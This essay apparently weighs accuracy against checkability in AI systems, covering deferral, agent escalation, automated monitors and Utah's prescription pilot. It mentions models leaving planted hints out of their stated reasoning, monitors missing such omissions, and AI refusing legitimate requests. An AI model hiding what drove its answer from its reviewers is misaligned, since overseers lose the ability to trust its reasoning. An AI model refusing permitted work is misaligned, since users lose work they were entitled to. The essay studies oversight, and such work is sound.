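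The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky is direct evidence against the second premise, because the AI's probability was more useful to a program that sorted the statements than to the people who judged them.

An office that wants to rely on B's 2.9% error rate also has to know that the figure is right. Two errors in 70 answers are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 10%. To narrow that range, someone has to check many more unmarked answers, so the office needs a period of thorough review before it can safely stop reviewing them.

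### Passing cases to the right person

A confidence threshold takes no account of who will answer the questions the AI passes on. Madras and colleagues, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a system to compare its own likely errors with those of the person who would take over. If d is 1 when the system passes a case on and 0 when it answers, training tries to minimise:

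Loss on one case = (1 − d) × AI's loss + d × (person's loss + cost of asking)

Suppose the law office has ten questions about public holidays and ten about foreign law, and the paralegal has time for ten.

| | AI right | Paralegal right |
|---|---|---|
| Public holidays | 70% | 98% |
| Foreign law | 50% | 45% |

A confidence threshold sends the foreign-law questions to a person because the AI is less sure of them. The office then averages 11.5 right answers out of 20, fewer than the 12 it would get from the AI alone. A system that has learned to defer sends the holiday questions to a person instead, and the average rises to 14.8.

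*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "pass this to the person" as one more answer the model can choose. Its training objective leads to the best division of work between the model and the person when the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

Both methods need a record of how the person decided similar cases. If the office hires a new paralegal, or the old one gets tired, the learned division of cases may be wrong. The rule also picks the better of two options even when both are bad. In the example, it leaves the foreign-law questions with an AI that is wrong half the time, though the office should probably decline them or hire a specialist.

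Learning to defer helps a person and an AI share work, but it doesn't let the person oversee the cases the AI keeps. For example, the paralegal answers the ten holiday questions the AI defers, but never sees the AI's foreign-law answers.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can use its uncertainty to decide whether to act or pass the decision to a person. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent's confidence discriminated well between its successes and failures, users could set a confidence level above which they accept its work and below which they defer to a person. But the confidence of the most accurate agent on their leaderboard is barely better than chance at separating the two, so this rule would send many successes to a person and accept many failures.

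They also asked for each agent's confidence after it had finished the task. That is soon enough to stop a draft from reaching a client, but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. To escalate in time, an agent has to recognise its uncertainty before each consequential action.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that takes 20 steps, each with the 2.9% error rate of B's unmarked answers, has about a 44% chance of making at least one error if the errors are independent. A confidence threshold that works for single answers may therefore be far too low for an agent.

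Some agents stop more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

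Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The study didn't measure how many mistakes the agent would have made if it hadn't stopped, or how many it did make when it kept going. A company would need both figures before relying on an agent to decide when it needs supervision.

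### When software does the checking

Citations and legible reasoning can also reduce errors without a human reader, if software can do the reading.

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant that makes 1,000 claims with citations, and the sources don't support 100 of them. If nobody opens the links, all 100 reach clients. The office could instead have another model compare each claim with its source and block those that don't match. In the SourceCheckup study of medical answers, an AI checker agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time. If the office's checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, it blocks 88 of the unsupported claims and, by mistake, 108 of the supported ones. The office then sends out 804 claims, of which 12 (1.5%) lack support.

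This works only if the checker makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Liu and colleagues, who proposed written records of AI reasoning patterns, object that a model judging another model has no outside standard of truth. If training has taught a model an error, asking it repeatedly will reproduce the error. Models acting as judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own work. If the checker missed half of the unsupported claims because it misread the sources in the same way as the first model, 50 of the 842 claims sent out would lack support, which at 6% is still better than 10%.

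A model can also read another model's written reasoning and block answers that look wrong. The small verifier in OpenAI's prover-verifier game already learns to judge solutions this way. On 1,000 questions, a monitor as accurate as the human reviewer assumed earlier would let through 640 right answers from the model trained only for accuracy and 540 from the more legible one, with 40 wrong answers from each. An operator without human reviewers would therefore choose the model trained only for accuracy, unless training for legibility stopped lowering accuracy.

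A monitor also can't detect what the reasoning leaves out. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, models used hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. A program that reads the same text as a person has no better way to find such omissions.

Software can replace a reviewer most fully when it can test the result itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch produced mathematical advances. By contrast, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

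Most research agents don't have a checker as strong as FunSearch's. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process, mainly in computing. Developers released the code for 83% of them, but released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Nine systems used their own results to choose what to do next. Seven of those only re-ran their work mechanically, and the only one with an externally validated check inside the loop predated language-model agents. Re-running code can confirm that it gives the same number, but not that the experiment was a fair comparison. The researchers treat these shares as rough, partly because two people classifying the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about released files.

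The second premise is therefore false for any signal that software can reliably act on. It is still roughly true where no reliable automatic check exists, such as when the accountant has to decide whether a manager's email is credible evidence of new funding.

### What still favours a person

Whether a better signal strengthens oversight depends partly on who can read it. A program can easily compare a confidence of 60% with a threshold, while a specific doubt, such as whether Good Friday counts as a business day, is more useful to a paralegal. But another model might also be able to look up the answer, so stating the doubt precisely mostly delays automation rather than preventing it.

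The choice of threshold matters more, because the person who sets it may not bear the loss from an error. Suppose a check costs the law office $5 and always catches an error, while an undetected error costs the office $50 and the client another $500. If the office counts only its own losses, it should check answers with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it also counts the client's losses, it should check answers with more than a 0.9% chance. B's unmarked answers have a 2.9% chance of being wrong, so the office would send them out unreviewed under the first threshold but check them under the second.

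The office also has to decide what to do with the time it saves. Suppose the paralegal used to check all 100 answers each week and catch every error. With B, the office could cut the paralegal's hours and have only 30 answers checked. It could also keep the hours and take on 333 questions a week, and the paralegal would still check 100 answers. The other 233 would go out unreviewed, with about seven errors. The paralegal would review as many answers as before, but clients would now receive some errors.

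The paralegal can use a small part of the saved time to spot-check the unreviewed work. If she checks seven of every 70 unmarked answers, she will find about one error in every five batches while B works normally. If a change in the law raises the error rate to 10%, she will find about two in every three batches. She would probably notice the increase within a few weeks, but would have caught few of the errors.

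### How programmers loosened their review of Claude Code

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

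This supports Anthropic's view that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, but it doesn't show that they oversee it as well as they would by approving each one. The study didn't compare how many errors each approach caught, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

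Better signals may not have caused the change either. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this to suggest that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. Users can review an agent less closely because it has worked well for them so far, even if they don't know where it fails.

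Elsewhere, people were less involved in the harder work. When agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so both figures are upper limits.

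Software is also an unusually favourable case, because programmers can run code to find out whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. The company recommends that regulators require that people can monitor agents and intervene, instead of requiring people to approve every action. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that recommendation.

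### How Utah plans to loosen review of prescriptions

In a Utah pilot, evidence decides, at least in principle, when doctors can review an AI's prescriptions less closely. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and can issue a first prescription for an acne cream or gel. Doctors are involved in the first 100 prescriptions. They review the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and only a sample from then on.

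The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes each stage depend on results. The office's summary of a related pilot lists similar conditions for Legion, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Legion: psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | Two physicians approve every one | A physician reviews the first 250 |
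| Agreement needed to move on | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" | Over 98% |
| Review afterwards | Weekly | The next 1,000, with over 99% agreement needed |
| Later review | Monthly audit of at least 10% | Monthly random sample |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the AI to block a case or pass it to a person. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. The two accounts of the Nolla pilot don't match completely, because the state requires good results "across hundreds of cases" before the first stage ends, and 100 prescriptions are too few to meet that requirement.

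During the first stage, the physicians' reviews produce the evidence for ending them. Good oversight therefore makes later autonomy possible, which the argument for a clean division between the two kinds of reliability leaves out.

The conditions also show why several stages are better than one. Suppose physicians would disagree with 3% of Legion's renewals. The first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, so the AI would have about a 13% chance of passing. It would have almost no chance of passing the second stage, which allows at most nine in 1,000. But physicians review those 1,000 renewals only after they go to pharmacies, so about 30 renewals that a physician would disagree with would already have been sent.

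Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of whether an AI is right. In early data from a third pilot, run by the company Doctronic, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. If two doctors would often choose different creams for the same patient, an AI could fall short of 95% agreement without making a medical error. An AI and a physician could also make the same mistake.

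Utah has also tightened the conditions. Doctronic's pilot originally moved to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. A good average across all drugs could otherwise have hidden poor results for one group. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, physicians still had to authorise every request about three months after launch. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

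State regulators have to approve the benchmarks, so the company doesn't set the thresholds alone. The hard stops are fixed rules, so the AI can't avoid them by being confident. The state also requires companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That may be hard to achieve, because a company that pays physicians to take escalated cases could save money by sending them fewer.

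The pilot also keeps some review capacity. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. If a serious failure or injury occurs, the AI must stop prescribing alone and physicians must again review every case. That safeguard requires the company to still have enough physicians available, perhaps long after it has stopped needing them for routine work.

Sampling can't replace the original reviews. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong. An audit of 10% of the prescriptions has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and on average would find one every two months. By the time an audit finds an error, the patient may already have used the medicine. The state can use the audits to check whether the system is getting worse, but no one reviews most patients' prescriptions.

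### The properties compared

Researchers have measured some of the benefits in this table. Others are inferences from definitions, worked examples or related experiments.

| Property | With a reviewer | Without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher success rate | Measured: recruiters made 84.8% right decisions with an almost perfect AI and 75.4% with one that was right 75% of the time. | Inferred from the definition: fewer errors, if the AI abstains as often as before. |
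| Consistency | Inferred: errors are easier to locate, but trying again helps less. | Inferred: testing in advance shows which tasks to keep from the agent. |
| Expressed uncertainty | Measured: seeing an AI's probabilities didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. | Measured with partial review: a program that passed only doubtful statements to people beat people who judged them all. Inferred: the confident answers can go out alone if the operator accepts their error rate. |
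| Abstention | Inferred: a competent reviewer can answer the declined questions. | Measured: a simple safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of four models' errors, along with some right answers. |
| Checkable citations | Inferred: each check is quicker, so a reviewer can catch more errors in the same time. | Measured: an AI checker agreed with doctors about 88% of claims and sources. Inferred: such a checker can block unsupported claims. |
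| Legible reasoning | Measured: people judged solutions faster and more accurately as training for legibility progressed. | Measured: that training lowered accuracy. Inferred: a monitor can block some errors, but not those the reasoning hides. |
| Machine-checkable output | Inferred: the reviewer only has to confirm that the software checked the right claim. | Measured: FunSearch's automatic evaluator let it make real mathematical advances. Inferred: the benefit is smaller where the software tests only part of the claim. |

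## What customers say they want

A confidence signal can help a paralegal review an AI's answers, or it can let the law office stop reviewing most of them. Which happens depends partly on what customers want. A customer who says "I want AI I can trust" may want an AI that makes so few errors that nobody has to check its work, or may expect errors and want them to be easy to find.

A survey can easily fail to show which kind of reliability customers want. Suppose it asks lawyers whether they would like to spend less time checking AI answers. A lawyer who checks 100 answers for six minutes each spends ten hours on it. An AI accurate enough to go unchecked would save all ten hours, and one whose answers took a minute each to check would save more than eight. The lawyer would say yes with either product in mind.

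A more useful survey would make people choose between products like Systems B and C from earlier. Out of 100 answers, C gets 86 right but doesn't indicate which might be wrong, while B gets 80 right and flags its low-confidence answers. C is better for customers who won't check any answers, and B is better for those who have time to check 30. Anthropic has published two interview studies of what people want from AI, but neither reports a choice like this.

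### What 80,508 Claude users said

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. One person's worries could fall into several categories, and the average was 2.3 categories per person.

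Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. The category combines inaccurate answers, fake citations, and checking that takes too much work for AI to be worth using. It would therefore include both people who never want to check anything and people who want real citations to check against.

Complaints about checking also appear in other categories. One American said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Anthropic lists this quotation under misinformation, which otherwise covers problems such as deepfakes and propaganda. About 18% of people talked about AI taking up their time or making them busier, nearly all from experience. Some meant time spent checking, but others meant that their workplaces now expected more of them. The 26.7% is therefore not a count of the people who find checking a burden.

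Anthropic also found that 37% of people said at some point in the interview that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, including 29% who had seen it happen themselves. Only 22% talked about AI helping them make better decisions. Of the five areas in which Anthropic compared benefits and harms, decision-making was the only one where more people mentioned the harm.

People in law, finance, government and healthcare brought up AI's effect on decisions at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions. Perhaps they check its work anyway and catch errors before acting on them, in which case quicker checks would help them a lot. Or they may use AI for more decisions, and so see more of its successes and failures. Software developers who described benefits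 mostly talked about how much more they could build alone, which doesn't show whether they would rather have fewer errors or easier checks.

Another 21.9% worried about human autonomy and agency. Some feared that AI would make decisions without oversight, which suggests they want a person to keep reviewing its work. But the category also includes fears of becoming passive and of having to use AI against one's will. The totals don't show how many people who worried about errors also wanted to keep a reviewer.

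A smaller group, 11.7%, complained that AI has too many restrictions. They mostly objected to safety measures that block legitimate requests. An AI that admits it doesn't know an answer isn't blocking a request, so the figure doesn't show that people would object to such admissions.

When the interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, many wanted to hand work over. The largest group (18.8%) wanted AI to handle routine tasks so they could focus on more valuable ones, and 11.1% wanted more time for family, hobbies or rest. None of the nine categories of wishes was about making AI's work easier to check. The question may partly explain this, because it let people wish for an AI that makes no errors.

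The participants were active Claude users, so the study probably missed many people who had given up on AI because of its errors. Anthropic, which sells Claude, ran the study, and its own model asked the questions, sorted the answers and helped pick the quotations. A frequent complaint may also not be the most important one. Many people mentioned unreliability alongside other worries, and concern about jobs and the economy best predicted their overall attitude to AI.

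### What professionals said about checking

In a smaller study, Anthropic (2025) used the same kind of AI interviewer to talk to 1,250 professionals about their work, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. It recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists, while technical limitations came up in 27%. The scientists wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but they mostly used it for tasks such as writing, coding and reviewing the literature.

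The 79% has the same ambiguity as the larger study's 26.7%. Individual complaints from the two studies are easier to sort:

| Who complained | Complaint | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | AI can't summarise material for a funding application without making things up | Fewer errors |
| Researcher | A long series of answers was consistent, confident and subtly wrong | Errors that are easier to notice |
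| Chemical engineer | The answer changes with the wording of the question | Steadier behaviour |
| Employee in Brazil | It took photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong | An AI that accepts correction |
| Mathematician | Checking the output takes about as long as the AI saves | Quicker checks, or so few errors that checking is unnecessary |
| Information security researcher | Having to check every detail defeats the purpose of using an agent | A way to check fewer details, or so few errors that checking is unnecessary |

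An AI that never made mistakes would satisfy all six people, so complaints like these can show that somebody would value easier checking, but not that they would prefer it to higher accuracy. Anthropic also chose which quotations to publish, so the quotations illustrate the kinds of complaint people have, but not how common each kind is. The company released the transcripts of the 1,250 interviews, so other researchers could re-sort them with separate categories for errors and for the effort of checking.

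The professionals expressed some interest in staying involved. All 125 creative workers wanted to remain in control of what they produced. Across the study, 65% of participants described AI's main role as working with them rather than doing tasks for them, although Anthropic's records of how people use Claude show a more even split. And 48% had considered moving towards jobs managing and overseeing AI.

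That last figure is weaker evidence of a demand for oversight than it seems, because it concerns people's careers, not the products they want. One communications professional expected AI to take over most of the job except tasks such as prompting and quality control. Some lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers who can't yet use AI at work expected the rules to change to let them automate many of their tasks.

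Companies that sell to professionals have sometimes promised both kinds of reliability at once. LexisNexis advertised legal citations that were linked, which would appeal to lawyers who intend to check them, and free of hallucinations, which would appeal to lawyers who would rather not check.

### A federal rule about admitting uncertainty

US federal purchasing rules require language models to express uncertainty. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Language models that agencies buy must be politically neutral and truthful, and to be truthful they must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or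 contradictory". The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

In the same passage, the government tells models to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, so it is asking for fewer errors as well as admitted doubt. The duty to admit doubt depends only on the state of the evidence, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose an employee asks how much notice a lease requires. The lease clearly says 60 days, but the model misreads it and answers "90 days" with 55% confidence. The wording doesn't require the model to express doubt, because the reliable information is complete.

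Suppose the employee asks how many people died in a medieval battle, and historians disagree. The model has to mention the disagreement even if it can report the literature without error. The employee then learns something true about the subject, but this doesn't help anyone find the model's mistakes. The memorandum also doesn't require the model to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

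Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- a policy describing acceptable and unacceptable uses of the model
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, which often includes test scores
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

A vendor could supply all four compulsory items without measuring how often its model expresses uncertainty. An agency can also ask for optional items if it thinks the planned use calls for them. These include scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, the model's instructions for responding when information is incomplete, and features that make it cite its sources. They would help a reviewer far more than the compulsory items.

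OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. But someone has to detect the violation first, and OMB's memorandum doesn't include a test for doing so. A fair test would need questions with settled answers as well as questions on which the records conflict, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by adding "sources may differ" to every answer.

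Requirements can be more exact than this. Utah's conditions for loosening physicians' review of AI prescriptions specify both the level of performance required and who judges it, though they come from a regulator rather than a customer.

### Vendors that test themselves

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate their own models. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that an earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention this requirement. Vendors can choose tests on which their models do well, or tune the models for popular tests. They also decide how much detail to put in the summary documents. Users' reports go to the vendor, which has an interest in downplaying problems.

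Hickok has interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who all wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluations. They also said that evaluations should be independent and that vendors should disclose risks before an agency starts using a system. These buyers want to check vendors' claims about a system as a whole. But an independent evaluation could show that a model gets 90% of benefit claims right without showing a clerk which claims it got wrong.

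Existing contracts are another weak point, because agencies have to add the new terms to them only "to the extent practicable" and before using an option to extend the contract. Hickok notes that most leading developers already had federal contracts. One of them, xAI, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so an agency that found a change impracticable could keep the old terms until March 2027, nine months before the memorandum expires.

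Hickok also doubts that the rule can work at all, arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. But models do have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, although readers couldn't tell this from the text. A contract could require vendors to measure how well a model's answers convey this information.

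### How the Department of Energy changed the wording

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, implements OMB's memorandum. The letter's definitions repeat the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The attached contract clause, which is what binds a contractor, instead calls for factual and accurate outputs "with documented limitations".

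The change puts warnings about possible errors in the manual instead of in each answer. The contractor has to document the system's known failures, including the subjects on which it is less reliable, and tell users when a person should review its output. This would help with a system like the law office's Assistant A, which fails only on deadlines, because staff could learn from the manual to check every deadline. It would help little with Assistant B, which can make errors on any kind of question.

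The clause also protects reviewers by requiring the contractor to agree that the AI's outputs are only advisory, and not to present them as a replacement for human judgment in decisions with legal or other significant effects. The contractor also can't design the system in a way that hides the limits of its reliability. These terms favour oversight more clearly than anything in OMB's rule about uncertainty.

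The department also wants fewer errors, and it is more specific about this. Its staff should include minimum accuracy levels in requests for bids, and contractors must keep the results of accuracy tests in areas relevant to the government's work. The letter sets no minimum for how often a system flags uncertainty. The clause does require tests that compare ambiguous with straightforward prompts, but only to check for political neutrality, so a model could pass by giving equally confident wrong answers about both parties.

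Contractors must confirm every year that the system still complies, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a violation. The letter also mentions independent testing, including tests of how a system resolves ambiguity, but sets no passing standard. For now, the letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run many of the department's laboratories, because the policy is hard to apply to research.

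### Source links, reasoning steps and government tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, at one point asked for nearly everything that helps a reviewer. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), circulated in March, repeated the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and added a paragraph on human oversight. A system that reasoned, searched for information or acted as an agent would have to summarise the steps between the request and the result, and cite its sources with direct links and relevant excerpts.

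GSA's officials clearly wanted checks that take less work, but this was only a draft and doesn't show what contractors agreed to supply. A summary of a model's steps may also leave out what drove its answer, such as the hints that Anthropic's researchers planted in their questions.

The draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a contractor's own policies, which is similar to Claude users' complaint about restrictions. GSA wanted a model that admits when the evidence is poor but doesn't decline work because of those policies.

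GSA revised the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft kept the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix violations before they could lose a contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the government also kept the right to run its own tests of truthfulness without revealing them. Secret tests partly address Hickok's objection, since a vendor can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen.

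Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies with major concerns about parts of this draft clause, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The blog Inside Government Contracts reports that GSA announced the final version on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is an important feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley.

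In the final version, contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy. The same sentence says that they "must acknowledge uncertainty", but doesn't make clear whether reasonable efforts are enough for that too. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can still run automated tests for truthfulness and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors also have seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially less truthful. But a truthfulness test may count only wrong answers, so GSA would have to choose to measure whether the model admits doubt as well.

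Even a willing contractor may be unable to comply fully. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from a coalition of government contractors, points out that several requirements assume a contractor owns and runs the underlying model, while most contractors only use or build on someone else's. Such a contractor can instruct the model to express doubt but usually can't retrain it. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, retraining improved a small model's calibration far more than instructions did. If larger models respond similarly, a contractor's instructions could make a model express doubt more often without making those expressions much more informative, and agencies would need the model's developer to improve its calibration.

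## What customers choose and what developers optimise for

Customers influence developers through what they buy as well as what they say. If enough law offices cancelled System C, which is right more often, and subscribed to System B, which flags its doubtful answers, developers would have a reason to build more systems like B. This argument depends on three premises:

1. Buyers can observe whether a product has the properties that help reviewers.
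2. They choose products partly for those properties.
3. Developers respond by training for them, instead of for accuracy alone.

Demand could also push the wrong way. Buyers who can't tell good citations from bad ones may reward whichever product has the most links.

### What a buyer can see

During a week's trial, the law office can easily count an assistant's citations and notice when it declines to answer. To find out whether the citations support the claims, the office has to open them. Checking calibration takes even longer because it requires many questions. If a system's answers marked "90%" confident are right only 75% of the time, it still has about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 of them right. The office also has to know the right answer to every test question, so it must do much of the work it wanted the assistant to save.

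When an AI declines to answer, the user notices straight away but never sees the error it might have made.

People also rarely open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

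Google said the study used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The method does have weaknesses, since Pew Research Center re-ran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, and the summaries may have changed by then. Pew also counted only the first three links in each summary, so it probably missed some clicks. But even if the true figure were five times as high as Pew's, people would have opened a cited source on only one visit in twenty.

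A low click rate can be sensible. Someone who looks up a film's running time loses little if the answer is wrong, so under the threshold rule from earlier, checking isn't worthwhile. A lawyer preparing a court filing has far more reason to open a link. The people who saw Google's summaries also hadn't chosen a product for its citations, because the summaries appeared on a free search page.

People react to an AI's misplaced confidence when they find out about it immediately. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to 50 questions about capital cities, and learned after each one whether they had decided well. For one group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions. That group scored lower, even in the later rounds, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy again. Each group had only 25 people, and customers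 rarely get such prompt feedback, but the result suggests that a few confident errors can do lasting damage to a product's usefulness.

### What people prefer when they compare answers

The largest set of direct comparisons comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They built a website where people could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models with web search, and vote for the better one. In seven weeks they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They then estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning:

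Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in the models' strength + β × difference in the feature))

A positive β means answers with more of the feature tend to win. The last column shows how a one-unit advantage affects which of two otherwise equal answers wins. A unit is one step on the researchers' normalised scale, not one link or one word.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
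| Greater length | 0.33 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.21 | 55% |
| More claims with a supporting citation | 0.29 | 57% |
| More claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If people choose products the same way, a developer can gain as much by adding loosely related links as by finding ones that support the claim.

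The evidence for that conclusion is only correlational. An answer with many cited claims also tends to contain more information, so voters may have liked the information rather than the citations. The study also relied on an AI model to judge whether the citations supported the claims, in a sample of about 800 conversations.

Another of the researchers' tests supports this second reading. They entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, on a general chat site and hid the citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but on factual questions they preferred the version with search. People seem to value what a search adds to an answer, even when they have no links to check.

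Experiments on abstention give less support to the second premise. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI, some right and some wrong. In four of the five groups, the AI also sometimes declined to answer. Participants were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied when the AI declined. They preferred wrong answers to no answer, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

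In some groups the AI explained that it had declined because it had found too little information or because its information conflicted. These explanations raised satisfaction when the AI declined occasionally, but not when it did so often. Even people who saw only a few explained refusals were slightly less satisfied on average than people who saw none. Participants also did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes declined, so Nahar and colleagues found no sign that careful abstention makes users trust a model's other answers more.

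These participants rated answers to general questions that the researchers had chosen, so a wrong answer did them no harm. Someone who has booked a flight on the wrong day because of a chatbot might rate the options differently.

Hedged answers have a more mixed record. In the experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, first-person hedges helped people answer more accurately. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) notes that the same hedges made people less confident in the AI's answer and less willing to act on it. Both effects are appropriate when the AI is wrong half the time, but a company that tracks how often users accept its answers would record a decline.

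*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which a moderate amount of expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either extreme. Users may therefore accept some doubt if it doesn't accompany every answer. Preferences probably differ between people. *Why Bother Me Again?* predicts that those who strongly want a firm answer will choose to hide uncertainty, which would support letting each user decide how much to see. It also cites an experiment, based on imagined scenarios, in which people were more willing to accept an AI's help if they kept final approval. This is some evidence that people want oversight itself.

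Users may also dislike an AI that makes them doubt themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an AI that had one of four personas, which differed in how much they flattered or agreed with the user. People were less satisfied with the "objective" persona than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). They became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, although the evidence that this rate differed across the four personas was borderline. The study concerns flattery, so it provides little evidence about how users respond to calibrated doubt.

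### Whether customers would pay more

None of these participants paid for the answer they preferred, and a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether somebody would cancel a subscription.

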